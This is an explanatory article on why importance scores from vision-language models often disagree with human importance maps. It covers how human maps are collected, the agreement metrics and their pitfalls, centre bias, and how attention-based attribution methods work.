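# Why word and region importance scores from vision-language models can disagree with human judgments of importance

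## What a model uses and what people point to

A vision-language model takes an image and a piece of text and returns a matching score, an answer or a description. Attribution methods give each image region and each word a number meant to show how much it contributed to the output. Researchers often compare these numbers with records of what people looked at, marked or highlighted while doing the same task, and the two frequently disagree. The disagreement can have several causes, not all of which concern how the model reaches its answers.

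### Patches and tokens

A vision-language model's image encoder divides a picture into small squares, called patches, rather than into objects such as rackets or people, and turns each patch into a list of numbers. Vo's introductory book *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) gives 16 by 16 pixels as an example of a patch size. Google's Gemma 3 uses patches of 14 by 14 pixels on an image of 896 by 896, which makes 4,096 patches. Gemma 3 then averages neighbouring patches until 256 visual tokens remain, which are the units that the language part of the model processes (*Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models*, 2026). Each token covers a square 56 pixels wide, which in a wide shot of a tennis match could hold the ball, part of the racket and some sky.

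The model also receives text as tokens. A text token is generally smaller than a word and larger than a character, according to *Stochastic Dynamics of Generative AI* (2026), though short common words are often single tokens. When a word is split into several tokens, their scores have to be combined to give one score for the word. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists the choice of unit (token, word, phrase or sentence) as an open problem in attribution for language models.

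Each visual token corresponds to a location in the image, but the encoder lets patches exchange information, so a token may also carry context from elsewhere, as *ConvCue* (2026) points out. So a high score on a patch of sky doesn't necessarily mean that the sky mattered.

### Contrastive and generative models

A contrastive model encodes the image and the text separately and outputs a single number for how well they match. Radford and colleagues trained the best-known example, CLIP, on 400 million image-text pairs (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). Contrastive training raises the similarity of matching pairs and lowers that of mismatched ones (*CLIP Is Shortsighted*, 2026). Because a contrastive model cannot answer a question in words, a user has to give it candidate captions, such as "a photo of tennis" and "a photo of badminton", and take the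 one with the higher score.

A generative model writes its answer one token at a time. It reads visual tokens and text tokens as one stream but, as the *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (2026) notes of the usual design, generates only text. For an image $I$, a question $q$ and an answer of $n$ tokens $y_1, \dots, y_n$, the probability of the whole answer is a product of single steps:

$$p(y \mid I, q) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(y_t \mid I, q, y_{<t})$$

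Here $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens already written. The model thus makes a separate prediction at every step, with those tokens as part of its input.

Both generative and contrastive models are in current use. *MultiInpaintCOCO* (2026), a test of visual understanding in several languages, covers five generative models and seven contrastive ones. The two families also share parts, since the Gemma and Qwen models in that test are generative but use image encoders from SigLIP, a contrastive family.

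### A tennis photo

In an invented example, a photo shows a player with a raised racket, a net and the white lines of the court. The question is "What sport is being played?" and the model answers "tennis". A group of people marks the regions and words that mattered for the answer, and an attribution method scores the same parts for the model. In the figures below, which are also invented, the four regions share 100 points and the tokens of the question share another 100.

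| Part of the input | People's marks | Model's attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Player | 30 | 10 |
| Racket | 50 | 15 |
| Net | 15 | 25 |
| Court lines | 5 | 50 |
| "What" | 5 | 20 |
| "sport" | 70 | 30 |
| "is" | 0 | 5 |
| "being" | 0 | 5 |
| "played" | 25 | 10 |
| "?" | 0 | 30 |

A heatmap, or saliency map, shows region scores as colours over the photo. A human importance map records the places people marked. In this example, the heatmap would be brightest along the court lines, while the human importance map would be brightest on the racket.

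*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines an attribution as a list of contributions, one for each part of the input, relative to a baseline. The baseline is a reference input that stands for absence, such as an all-black image. Under this definition, the score of 50 for the court lines means that they account for half of what the four regions together added to the model's confidence in "tennis". It does not mean that the lines are good evidence of tennis, or that the model "looked" at them half the time. Attention weights, the numbers inside a transformer that set how much one token draws on another, are closer to a measure of where the model "looked", but they do not in themselves measure influence on the output.

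Word scores work the same way for the text. If "sport" scores 30 and "played" scores 10, then removing "sport" should lower the model's confidence in "tennis" more than removing "played". *Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a good attribution for generative models as one that ranks image and prompt tokens so that removing the top-ranked ones makes the likelihood of the response fall fastest. The table cannot show whether the photo or the question mattered more, because each has its own 100 points.

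For a generative model, researchers also have to specify which output the scores explain. If the model replies "The sport is tennis", the words "The sport is" are part of its input by the time it predicts "tennis", so they can receive scores too. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, measured this in a text-only model answering 120 questions. When every earlier token could receive a score, the model's own words received 29% of the total and the question received 25%. People who highlight a question can't mark words the model hasn't written yet, so researchers have to decide how to treat that 29% before comparing the scores with human highlights.

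### Reliance, faithfulness and plausibility

Reliance is what the model's output depends on, whether or not an attribution shows it. *Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) measures how probable the answer is when the model sees only certain regions, and how far that probability drops when those regions are missing. These two measures can disagree. If the racket alone is enough for the model to answer "tennis", and so is the net, then hiding either one changes little, while hiding both might change the answer. Neither region is necessary, but it would be odd to conclude that the model relied on nothing. Reliance therefore can't always be divided into one score per region, which causes some of the problems with attributions.

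The standard terms for judging explanations come from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020). Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning process, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. An attribution is faithful to the degree that its scores reflect how much the model relies on each word or region. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (Jin et al., 2023) distinguishes two senses of plausibility. In the broad sense, people look at the explanation and judge it. In the narrow sense, a researcher computes how similar the explanation is to features that people marked beforehand, for example by comparing a heatmap with a human importance map.

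An explanation can be plausible without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would find the highlighted content words more convincing and would make better decisions with their help, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, found that some real heatmap methods also produce maps that are independent of the model they are supposed to explain. Such maps may still look sensible. One reason, given by Leavitt and Morcos (2020) in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, is that methods based on gradients (how sharply the output responds to small changes in the input) tend to emphasise edges, which also stand out to people.

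If a model relies on something odd, a faithful heatmap of what it uses will look odd too. *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations* (Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar, 2021) describes an image classifier whose prediction for "tennis racket" changed 63% of the time when the people in the picture were hidden. A faithful heatmap for "tennis racket" would often have to mark the people, and most viewers would call it wrong even though the error is in the model.

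Asking people whether a map looks right cannot establish that it is faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg rule out human judgement of faithfulness altogether, because anyone able to judge it would already understand the model and need no explanation. Human-made labels are also unsuitable because they record what the model should do, and an explanation must also account for the model's mistakes.

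The remaining option is to change the input and see how the output changes. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines scores as faithful, with respect to a chosen set of changes, if they predict the effects of those changes within some tolerance and if the model's training covered inputs changed in that way. The second condition matters because a model's output may change simply because a photo has a greyed-out region and its training included no such photos. These tests are proxies for the model's reasoning, which nobody can observe directly, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that their results can vary across tasks and models.

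### Where a mismatch can come from

The tennis example involves the human importance map, the attribution and what the model relies on, but the table shows only the first two. These two can disagree for any of the following reasons, or for several at once.

**The human map may be incomplete, or the comparison may be badly scored.** People who marked the racket may have stopped there because it was enough to answer the question. Most would presumably agree, if asked, that the net and the lines also point to tennis, so their map leaves out evidence they would accept. Scores can also mislead because people differ from one another. In *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models*, Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 49 people on 200 photos. The gaze maps of two people doing the same task on the same photo correlated at only about 0.27 in one task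 and 0.25 in the other. The attention weights of one of their captioning models reached 0.24 on the first task. That is 89% of the human ceiling, the agreement between one person and another, though the score looks poor on its own.

**The attribution is wrong about what the model used.** Suppose that covering the racket sharply lowers the model's confidence in "tennis", while painting out the court lines changes nothing. Then the method was wrong to give the court lines a 50, perhaps because they are long, sharp edges. Yuan and colleagues show a real case of a method missing evidence in a photo of an officer in a cap. When they scored only each image patch's direct influence on the answer, the cap ranked 164th out of 176. When they also counted influence that passed through the words the model wrote before its answer, the cap ranked 2nd. The model and its answer were the same both times,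 so at least one ranking is wrong about what the model relied on.

**The model relies on evidence that people would not choose.** In this case, the model still answers "tennis" when the player and racket are covered, but changes its answer when the court markings are removed. *GLIMPSE* (Shen, 2025) reports a similar case. For the question "What type of court is this?", people mostly marked the player, while the model's heatmap was brightest on the orange surface and the lines. The model correctly answered that it was a clay court, and the surface is arguably better evidence for that than the player.

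The other evidence may also lie outside the picture. *Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) reports that "tennis" was the right answer to 41% of the questions beginning "What sport is" in an early dataset for visual question answering, the task of answering a written question about an image. A model trained on such data could often answer the tennis question correctly from a blank image. The table would still divide 100 points among the four regions, because its format requires it. *Visual Question Answering* (2016) reports that changing the question from "What are they doing?" to "What are they playing?" raised a system's accuracy on photos of seven sports, and that "What sport are they playing?" raised it further.

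The disagreement reveals something about the model's reasoning only if the model really relies on different evidence from people. It can also arise because the people or their task produced an incomplete record, or because the attribution method misstated what the model relied on. In all three cases, the human map highlights the racket and the model's map highlights the court lines. Sundararajan and colleagues reported that they could not think of an empirical test that would distinguish faults in the model, faults in the attribution method, and side effects of altering the input. *Neural Network Attributions* (2019) likewise treats the source of error in an odd heatmap as impossible to identify from the outside. That is probably too pessimistic when a researcher can combine several kinds of alteration, but the source cannot be identified from the heatmap alone.

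The causes of disagreement between model and human heatmaps are easy to confuse. An earlier study found a rank correlation of −0.20 between the two and concluded that these models focus on different regions from people. Shen obtained +0.25 with another attribution method, another model and possibly other images from the same dataset. Shen also ran deletion and insertion tests, which remove or restore the highest-scored patches first and measure how fast the model's confidence falls or recovers. Over the top 30% of patches, the deletion score was 0.589 for the human maps and 0.617 for the new method's heatmaps (lower is better), and the insertion scores were 0.502 and 0.424 (higher is better). On average, the human maps were a somewhat better guide to what this model relied on, so at least part of the remaining disagreement must come from the attribution. Redundant evidence may also explain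 some of it, since two maps that correlate at only 0.25 both found patches that the answer depended on.

Even when importance scores agree with human judgments, they may not show what the model used. If people mark a racket and an edge-sensitive method highlights its outline, the two maps will match well even when the model based its answer on the words "What sport" in the question.

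## Recording what people find important and scoring a heatmap against it

Researchers can't directly measure how much each part of an image mattered to a person answering a question about it, so they infer this from a task. People unblur parts of a blurred image, look at the image while a camera tracks their eyes, or draw around the evidence. These tasks produce different maps of the same image, so a heatmap's score depends on the task as well as on the formula used to compare the heatmap with the human map.

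### Uncovering a blurred picture

Researchers still test models against VQA-HAT ("HAT" is short for "human attention"), a set of human importance maps introduced in *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering* (Das, Agrawal and colleagues, 2016). Online workers saw a blurred photo and a question, and sharpened regions of the photo by rubbing over them with the mouse. Rubbing the same spot again made it sharper. On one photo of a game, people sharpened the floor for "What type is the surface?" and the area around the player and racket for "Which game is being played?".

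Das and colleagues tried three versions of the task. To compare them, they showed the partly sharpened photos to a second group of people and asked that group the same questions.

| What the first group saw | Accuracy of the second group |
|---|---|
| Blurred photo and question | 75.2% |
| Blurred photo, question and correct answer | 78.7% |
| Blurred photo, question, correct answer and sharp original | 71.2% |
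| (No blurring: second group saw the original photo) | 80.0% |

Workers who did not know the answer had to search for it, so they often sharpened large areas lightly and sometimes stopped too soon. Someone counting players might uncover two, answer "2" and never find the third. Workers who knew the answer kept going until they had found all the evidence for it. They had instructions to sharpen only as much as another person would need to answer. The maps were worst when workers also saw the sharp original, though in principle they should have been best. These workers could already see everything and found it hard to imagine what somebody without the original would need.

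Das and colleagues chose the version that showed workers the answer but not the original image. About 800 workers produced 58,475 maps for the training part of a question-answering dataset and 1,374 for the validation part. The maps record which regions of a blurred image the workers, who already knew the answer, deliberately chose as evidence for somebody else. Only the version that didn't show the answer records anything like a search.

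The second group's 78.7% is close to the 80.0% that people reached on untouched photos, so the marked regions are usually sufficient to answer the question. But for "What animal is present in the picture?", any region that includes the cat is sufficient, however large it is. Das and colleagues considered asking for the smallest sufficient region instead, but concluded that this is ill-posed at the pixel level. Someone could black out random pixels and people would probably still recognise the cat from the rest. The test also cannot detect evidence that workers left out because they already had enough, and payment per task encouraged them to stop early.

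Other researchers use mouse tasks as a cheap substitute for eye tracking, without asking participants a question. In SALICON, people move the mouse over a blurred photo, and the area around the cursor becomes sharp. In *BubbleView* (2017), they click to reveal small sharp areas. *Saliency Prediction in the Deep Learning Era* (2018) reports that BubbleView's clicks approximated eye fixations better than SALICON's mouse movements for any feasible number of participants below 60. This may be because clicking is slower and more deliberate.

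### Eye tracking

An eye tracker records fixations, the places where a person's eyes come to rest. Researchers usually place a blurred spot about one degree of visual angle wide at each fixation and add the spots up. Bylinskii, Judd and colleagues (2016), in *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?*, explain that this width roughly matches the area a person sees sharply at one time and allows for the tracker's error.

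Sood, Kögel and colleagues (2021), in *VQA-MHUG*, tracked the gaze of 49 people answering questions about photos, with three people for each of 3,990 question-image pairs. Participants read the question first and then looked at the photo for as long as they liked. To check the gaze maps, the researchers hid everything outside them on 300 photos and showed the results to two new people, who answered 62.43% of the questions correctly. The participants who saw the whole photos scored 63.87%. As with VQA-HAT, this shows that the mapped regions are sufficient for answering the questions, though only two people took part in the check.

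Gaze maps record where people searched as well as what they found. Park, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) point out in *Multimodal Explanations* that a person asked "What is the name of the restaurant?" may look at several other buildings before finding the restaurant. Those buildings are in the gaze map, although nobody would offer them as evidence. Gaze maps also miss things, because people can see something as large as a green court without looking directly at any part of it.

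The AiR-D dataset gives an idea of how much a gaze map depends on the question. For *Attention in Reasoning* (2022), Chen, Jiang and colleagues had 20 people wear a virtual-reality headset with a built-in eye tracker. Each person read a question, saw the photo for three seconds and then answered. The researchers picked questions that required a search, with the relevant objects covering at most 4% of the photo. For the 299 photos with gaze data for at least two questions, they compared the maps from different questions by rank correlation, which is 1 when two maps rank all regions in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated.

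| Part of the viewing time | Rank correlation between gaze for different questions |
|---|---|
| First second | 0.678 |
| Second second | 0.536 |
| Third second | 0.439 |
| All three seconds together | 0.709 |

People first look over the scene in much the same way whatever the question, and only then look at the objects relevant to it. Some of the decline could also come from different people's gaze patterns diverging over time, even when they have the same question. Still, the last row shows a problem with comparing a heatmap to a full gaze map. A model that ignored the question and predicted only how people look at this photo could agree with the gaze map rather well.

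The people in AiR-D answered 77.6% of the questions correctly, so the gaze data also includes looking that led to wrong answers. Chen and colleagues measured how far gaze on the relevant objects was above the average for the photo. When the step was to read off an object's property, such as its colour, gaze was 4.17 standard deviations above average among people who answered correctly and 2.03 among those who did not. People who answered incorrectly had often looked at something eye-catching but irrelevant, so a gaze map that pools everyone mixes evidence with distractions. A tendency to look at the middle of the picture does not explain the difference, because the two groups' average maps across all photos were almost identical (a correlation of 0.997).

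Sood and colleagues also compared their gaze maps with the other datasets when the datasets had photos in common or the team could show people the same photos again. They measured each dataset's bias towards the centre of the picture by correlating its maps with an artificial central spot.

| Maps | Instrument | Task | Agreement with VQA-MHUG gaze | Agreement with a central spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
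| Other VQA-MHUG participants | Eye tracker | Answer a question | 0.769 | 0.473 |
| AiR-D | Eye tracker | Answer a question | 0.710 | 0.523 |
| SALICON | Mouse | Look freely | 0.634 | 0.479 |
| VQA-HAT | Mouse | Sharpen the evidence | 0.612 | 0.339 |

A model that reproduced the VQA-HAT maps exactly would score only 0.612 against gaze, while one person's gaze scores 0.769 against another's. The VQA-HAT workers saw the same questions as the people whose gaze was tracked, yet their maps agree with gaze slightly less than the SALICON maps, which were collected without questions. The most likely reason is that people who are choosing evidence leave out the looking around that gaze and free mouse movement both include. Sood and colleagues also judged from examples that both mouse datasets mark too large an area.

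Collecting mouse data from more people does not make it match eye tracking. In *Saliency Prediction in the Deep Learning Era*, mouse data from 90 people predicted fixations less well than the eye movements of 10 people. *OpenVAM* (2026) found that SALICON also emphasises different kinds of objects than three eye-tracking datasets do, and suggests mouse tracking as a plausible cause. But the datasets contain different photos, which could account for some of that difference.

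### Boxes and outlines

Having people outline the evidence on a sharp photo avoids making them search a blurred one. For the VQA-X dataset, Park and colleagues showed workers the whole photo with the question and its answer, and the workers outlined the regions that "most prominently justify the answer". Three people did this for each photo. In side-by-side examples, their outlines follow objects more closely than the VQA-HAT maps and contain fewer irrelevant patches. This comparison was by eye because the two datasets share few photos.

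An outline records what a person would offer as a justification, which is closer to the ordinary meaning of "evidence" than gaze is. It doesn't record how the person arrived at the answer, and it makes importance all or nothing, so if a worker outlines both the racket and a corner of the net, they count equally. Some questions also have no natural outline. To justify "no" for "Is it cloudy?", a person could mark a piece of blue sky, which doesn't prove much, or the entire sky.

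Park and colleagues scored the same models against both kinds of map, which again covered different photos. The attention weights of their question-answering model had a rank correlation of 0.22 with the outlines and 0.22 with VQA-HAT. A second set of attention weights, from a part of the model that writes justifications, had correlations of 0.34 with the outlines and 0.40 with VQA-HAT.

Researchers often reuse boxes drawn for another purpose instead of asking people to mark what is important. In *Explanation Alignment*, Bang, Boggust and Satyanarayan used the boxes around labelled objects in a standard photo collection, and the position of the mouth in portraits, as the "human explanation" for a classifier's decision. This assumes that people would rely only on the object or the mouth. They also trained three models to recognise smiles, each 92% or 93% accurate. The highest-scoring point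 was on the mouth in 84% of portraits for one model, 39% for another and 0.2% for the third, whose scores tended to peak on the nose. The third model looks badly wrong if it is compared with the mouth alone, but people also recognise smiles from the cheeks and eyes. Bang and colleagues recommend comparing a model with every region that a person could reasonably use.

### Turning agreement into a number

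To compute a rank correlation, researchers usually reduce both maps to a grid of 14 by 14 cells and rank the cells in each. If $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of cell $i$, and there are $n$ cells without ties, then

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Das and colleagues chose this measure because a single setting can make a model's attention weights flatter or more peaked without changing their order. The measure needs a rule for ties, since every cell a worker left blurred has the same value. Das and colleagues added tiny random numbers to break the ties and averaged the result over three runs.

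Normalized scanpath saliency (NSS) uses the fixations themselves. It rescales the heatmap $s$ to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then averages its value at the $N$ fixated places $x_k$:

$$\text{NSS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{s(x_k)-\mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the heatmap. A score of 0 is what chance would produce, and a score of 1 means that the heatmap's values where people looked were, on average, one standard deviation above its mean. VQA-HAT contains no fixations, so Shen treated the top 5% of each averaged human map as if people had fixated there.

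The overlap of two maps $p$ and $q$, also called similarity or histogram intersection, is what they have in common once each adds up to 1:

$$\text{SIM} = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\min(p_i, q_i)$$

For outlines and boxes, researchers first turn the heatmap into a region by keeping the parts that score above a threshold. They then compute the intersection over union, $|H \cap S| / |H \cup S|$, which is the area shared by the human region $H$ and the heatmap region $S$ divided by the total area they cover.

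An invented picture with four patches shows how differently these formulas behave. The human map gives the patches values of 0.70, 0.20, 0.08 and 0.02. For NSS, we assume 100 fixations fall on the patches in the same proportions.

| Map | Patch values | Rank correlation | NSS | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human map against itself | 0.70, 0.20, 0.08, 0.02 | 1.0 | 1.07 | 1.00 |
| Nearly flat, same order | 0.27, 0.26, 0.24, 0.23 | 1.0 | 0.94 | 0.57 |
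| Sharp, top two swapped | 0.20, 0.70, 0.08, 0.02 | 0.8 | 0.14 | 0.50 |

The nearly flat map gets a perfect rank correlation although it barely distinguishes the patches. The sharp map has $d = (1, -1, 0, 0)$, so its rank correlation is $1 - 12/60 = 0.8$, even though its brightest patch is the wrong one. NSS penalises that mistake much more, but it hardly penalises flatness, because dividing by the standard deviation magnifies small differences. Only the overlap is clearly lower for the flat map, and its value of 0.57 is only slightly above the 0.55 that a uniform map, which contains no information, would get.

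The choice of threshold can matter as much. If a researcher keeps only the top patch of each map, the intersection over union with the human map is 1 for the flat map and 0 for the sharp one, but if the researcher keeps the top two, it is 1 for both. The pointing game, which Bang and colleagues also use, avoids the threshold by checking only whether the heatmap's highest point lies inside the human region. This test is easy to pass when the region is large. For example, all three smile models had their highest point on the skin of the face in more than 99% of portraits.

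Bylinskii and colleagues tested how scores change when a heatmap misses regions by deleting 75% of the above-average pixels from maps of real gaze. The overlap score fell 82% of the way from perfect to chance, while NSS fell 52%. A heatmap that marks only the racket, when people marked the racket, player and net, therefore scores much worse on overlap than on NSS. *Learning Grounded Reasoning from Human Gaze* (2026) uses a more recent measure for models that write out image coordinates as they reason. The measure blurs those points into a map and calculates how much more probable people's fixations are under that map than under a uniform one. It does not use the order or duration of fixations, and it does not measure the model's internal attention.

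### Centre bias and the VQA-HAT results

Das and colleagues compared their human maps with the attention weights of two question-answering models, a stacked attention network and a more accurate one called hierarchical co-attention, which produces separate maps for words, phrases and the whole question. They also included a saliency model, which predicts where people look when viewing a photo freely and never receives the question. The models' rank correlations with the human maps were as follows.

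| Map | All validation photos | After removing centred human maps |
|---|---|---|
| Another person | 0.623 | not given |
| Saliency model, no question | 0.497 | −0.063 |
| Hierarchical co-attention, whole question | 0.264 | 0.114 |
| Hierarchical co-attention, phrases | 0.256 | 0.048 |
| Stacked attention network | 0.249 | 0.038 |
| Hierarchical co-attention, words | 0.246 | 0.062 |

On all photos, a saliency model that was not given the question matched the human maps nearly twice as well as the best question-answering model did. This is because of centre bias. People tend to look at the middle of a picture, and photographers tend to put their subject there. An artificial spot in the centre of every photo had a rank correlation of 0.877 with the saliency maps and 0.458 with the human maps, and the second figure is higher than that of any question-answering model in the table.

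Das and colleagues then removed every human map that correlated positively with the central spot. The saliency model's correlation with the remaining maps fell below zero, while the best question-answering model had a small positive correlation of 0.114. This shows that the saliency model had led because it favoured the centre. It is weaker evidence for the question-answering models, because keeping only the photos where people's maps avoid the middle guarantees a bad score for any map that favours the middle.

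Removing centred maps also removes real evidence. The people who wrote the questions were looking at the photos and presumably asked about the prominent things in the middle. If the racket is in the centre, a heatmap that marks the centre is correct, and it would be odd to discard the photo for that reason.

Other corrections keep all the photos. Shuffled AUC takes pairs of places, one that people fixated in this photo and one that they fixated in other photos, and measures how often the heatmap scores the first one higher. Since fixations from other photos cluster in the middle, a plain central spot scores about 0.5, which is chance. Bylinskii and colleagues warn that this goes beyond removing an advantage and penalises maps that include centre bias. Information gain compares the heatmap $p$ directly with a map $b$ of the centre bias:

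$$\text{IG} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\left[\log_2 p(x_k) - \log_2 b(x_k)\right]$$

A score above 0 means that the heatmap predicts fixations better than the centre alone. Researchers add a small constant inside each logarithm, because a single fixation on a patch with a score of zero would otherwise make the result negative infinity. The uniform baseline in *Learning Grounded Reasoning from Human Gaze*, unlike a centre baseline, gives a model credit for placing its points near the middle.

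Newer models do not always share people's centre bias. *Emergent Goal-Directed Attention in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) compared people's fixations with image points predicted by Qwen and Gemma models, on photos that did not contain the object people were searching for. People looked near the middle in both free viewing and search, though less in search. The models' points favoured the middle only in free viewing. Part of a disagreement between people and models during search can therefore come from a human viewing habit unrelated to the evidence in the image.

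The earlier study that reported a rank correlation of −0.20 was *Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?* (2025), which scored two LLaVA models on VQA-HAT. This correlation is lower than any in the table for all photos, but it is hard to tell how much of the gap relates to the question without scoring a central spot by the same procedure.

### The human ceiling

A model's score is usually compared with the agreement between people, which is 0.623 in VQA-HAT. The best question-answering model reached 42% of that figure, and the saliency model reached 80%. A model can exceed this human ceiling because one person's map includes regions that person explored unnecessarily or by accident, and a map of what everybody has in common can predict a new person's map better.

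Bylinskii and colleagues measured the difference on 300 photos that 39 people had viewed freely. One person's gaze predicted the others' with an NSS of 1.65. By comparing larger and larger groups, they estimated that an unlimited number of people would reach 3.29. A model with an NSS of 1.65 would therefore reach 100% of the one-person ceiling but 50% of the ceiling for unlimited people.

Whether a single person scores higher than a central spot also depends on the measure. The person scored 1.65 on NSS, well above the spot's 0.92, but only 0.38 on overlap, below the spot's 0.45. One person makes only four to six fixations in two seconds, so their map has many empty areas where other people looked, and overlap is very sensitive to such gaps.

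Ceilings from different studies are not comparable for similar reasons. The ceiling of 0.769 between people in VQA-MHUG comes from broad gaze maps. Christian and colleagues found ceilings of only about 0.27 and 0.25. But they compared single people's maps on a 256 by 256 grid and gave them different tasks, so people in their study did not necessarily disagree more about what mattered.

### Gaze compared with four captioning models

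Christian and colleagues used their gaze data to test how a model's design affects its agreement with people. All 200 photos showed at least one person. In the Social task, 27 participants chose someone in the photo and said what that person was paying attention to. In the Describe task, 22 other participants described the whole scene.

The researchers trained four captioning models on the same captions, pairing each of two image encoders with each of two decoders, which write the text. One encoder was a convolutional network (CNN), which builds features from neighbouring pixels, and the other was a vision transformer (ViT), in which distant patches can exchange information directly. One decoder was an LSTM, an older design that carries a running memory from word to word. The other was a Transformer, which generates each new word using direct access to the earlier words and the image.

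The heatmaps were the decoders' attention weights, averaged over the caption's words, so the scores may not reflect what the caption depended on. Each Transformer decoder had 32 sets of attention weights, called heads, and the researchers used the head that best matched the human data on other photos. This selection should have helped the Transformers, since an LSTM has only one set.

They also measured how widely each map spreads, using its normalised entropy:

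$$H = -\frac{1}{\ln n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i \ln p_i$$

$H$ is 1 for a uniform map and 0 for a single bright patch. On a grid of 196 patches, $196^H$ is the number of patches the map effectively covers.

| Map | Social, % of human ceiling | Describe, % of human ceiling | Patches effectively covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's gaze | 100 | 100 | 18 to 26 |
| CNN with LSTM | 89 | 89 | about 195 |
| ViT with LSTM | 81 | 83 | about 195 |
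| CNN with Transformer | 74 | 60 | 91 to 118 |
| ViT with Transformer | 57 | 47 | 121 to 148 |

The decoder explained 43% of the variance in agreement and the encoder 9%. The LSTM models agreed best with people, although their maps were almost uniform, with an entropy of 0.999. The nearly flat map in the four-patch example has the same entropy and a perfect rank correlation. In both cases the patches are ranked well, but their scores barely differ. Without stretched colours, such a heatmap looks like an even tint over the photo.

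The LSTMs also outperformed the Transformers that shared their encoders on five other measures, in all 20 comparisons, so the result is not a quirk of rank correlation. This is less reassuring about flatness, because mixing a map with a uniform one changes only overlap and leaves the other four measures (NSS, the ordinary correlation coefficient and two versions of AUC) unchanged. Blurring the maps raised all four models' scores by between 3.5 and 14.4 percentage points of the ceiling, without changing the models' ranking.

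The LSTM models' maps also changed less between tasks than people's did, while the Transformers' maps changed more. On the same photo, people's average maps for the two tasks had a rank correlation of 0.66, compared with about 0.75 for the LSTM models and 0.35 for the Transformers.

Simple baselines did as well as any of the four models. The average of people's gaze on the other 199 photos, which is roughly a central spot, reached 94% of the ceiling in the Describe task. Outlines of the people in the photo reached 98% in the Social task. When the researchers removed the part of each correlation that the central spot could explain, the best model fell from 89% to 68% in the Social task and to 54% in the Describe task. All four models still agreed with people to some degree. Each LSTM still outscored the Transformer with the same encoder in both tasks, although the difference for the CNN pair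 in the Describe task was no longer statistically significant.

Two large pretrained generative models served as further baselines, without any training on these tasks.

| Model | Social, % of human ceiling | Describe, % of human ceiling | Social, centre removed | Describe, centre removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN with LSTM | 89 | 89 | 68 | 54 |
| Molmo 7B-D | 86 | 94 | 78 | 89 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 76 | 66 | 54 | 32 |

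Molmo, with 7 billion parameters, had about the same raw agreement as the best small model, which has around 63 million, but it kept much more of that agreement when the centre was discounted. Its maps also followed edges more closely than those of any other model. Molmo also generates text with a Transformer, so the small Transformers' low scores probably don't reflect a limit of the design. Qwen did worse than Molmo on every measure, possibly because its attention maps have only 8 by 8 cells, compared with Molmo's 28 by 28.

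Christian and colleagues acknowledge that their two decoders differ in size and depth as well as type, so type may not be the only cause of the gap. They also note that people must explore a new photo to find what is worth describing, whereas a model receives all 196 locations at once. A diffuse map may match gaze better simply because it covers the places where people looked and found nothing useful.

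## How importance scores are computed, and why methods give different maps

An attribution method takes a trained model, an input and one number to explain, such as the probability of "tennis", and returns a score for each patch or word. The main types of method measure different things. Some trace where information flows inside the model, some measure how the output changes when the input changes slightly, some compare the picture with an empty one, and some search for a small region that changes the output. So two methods can produce different heatmaps for the same answer even when both work as intended.

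### Attention weights and rollout

In every layer of a transformer, each token $i$ gathers content from other tokens. The layer gives each of them a weight and adds up their contents in those proportions:

$$o_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \operatorname{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

Here $v_j$ is the content that token $j$ passes on. The match between the $d$-dimensional vectors $q_i$ and $k_j$ sets the attention weight $\alpha_{ij}$. A raw attention heatmap shows the weights from the answer's tokens to the patches, usually averaged over heads and layers.

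A large weight doesn't guarantee a large effect, because the patch may have little content to pass on, or later layers may ignore it. Background patches that the model uses for storage can have large weights too. Raw attention also misses indirect routes, in which one patch passes content to a second patch and the second passes it to the answer. Attention rollout follows those routes by multiplying the attention matrices $A_\ell$ of all $L$ layers:

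$$R = \hat{A}_L \hat{A}_{L-1} \cdots \hat{A}_1, \qquad \hat{A}_\ell = \tfrac{1}{2}(A_\ell + \mathbf{1})$$

The identity matrix $\mathbf{1}$ represents the content each token keeps from itself. Suppose the answer has a weight of 0.4 on the net in the second layer, and the net has a weight of 0.5 on the racket in the first. Ignoring the factors of ½, that route adds 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 to the racket's score.

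Neither raw attention nor rollout takes the output into account. In CLIP, the image encoder never receives the text, so both methods produce the same heatmap of a photo for "holding" and "standing" (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *Grad-ECLIP*). In a generative model, the attention weights from the answer's tokens depend on the question, but they don't separate evidence for the answer "tennis" from evidence against it.

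Yuan and colleagues keep the idea of routes but replace the attention weights with a matrix $W$. Each entry measures how far the content from one token points in the same direction as the update that the receiving token gets. They then add up routes of every length, with $\gamma$ setting how much the longer ones count:

$$R = \gamma W + \gamma^2 W^2 + \gamma^3 W^3 + \dots = (\mathbf{1} - \gamma W)^{-1} - \mathbf{1}$$

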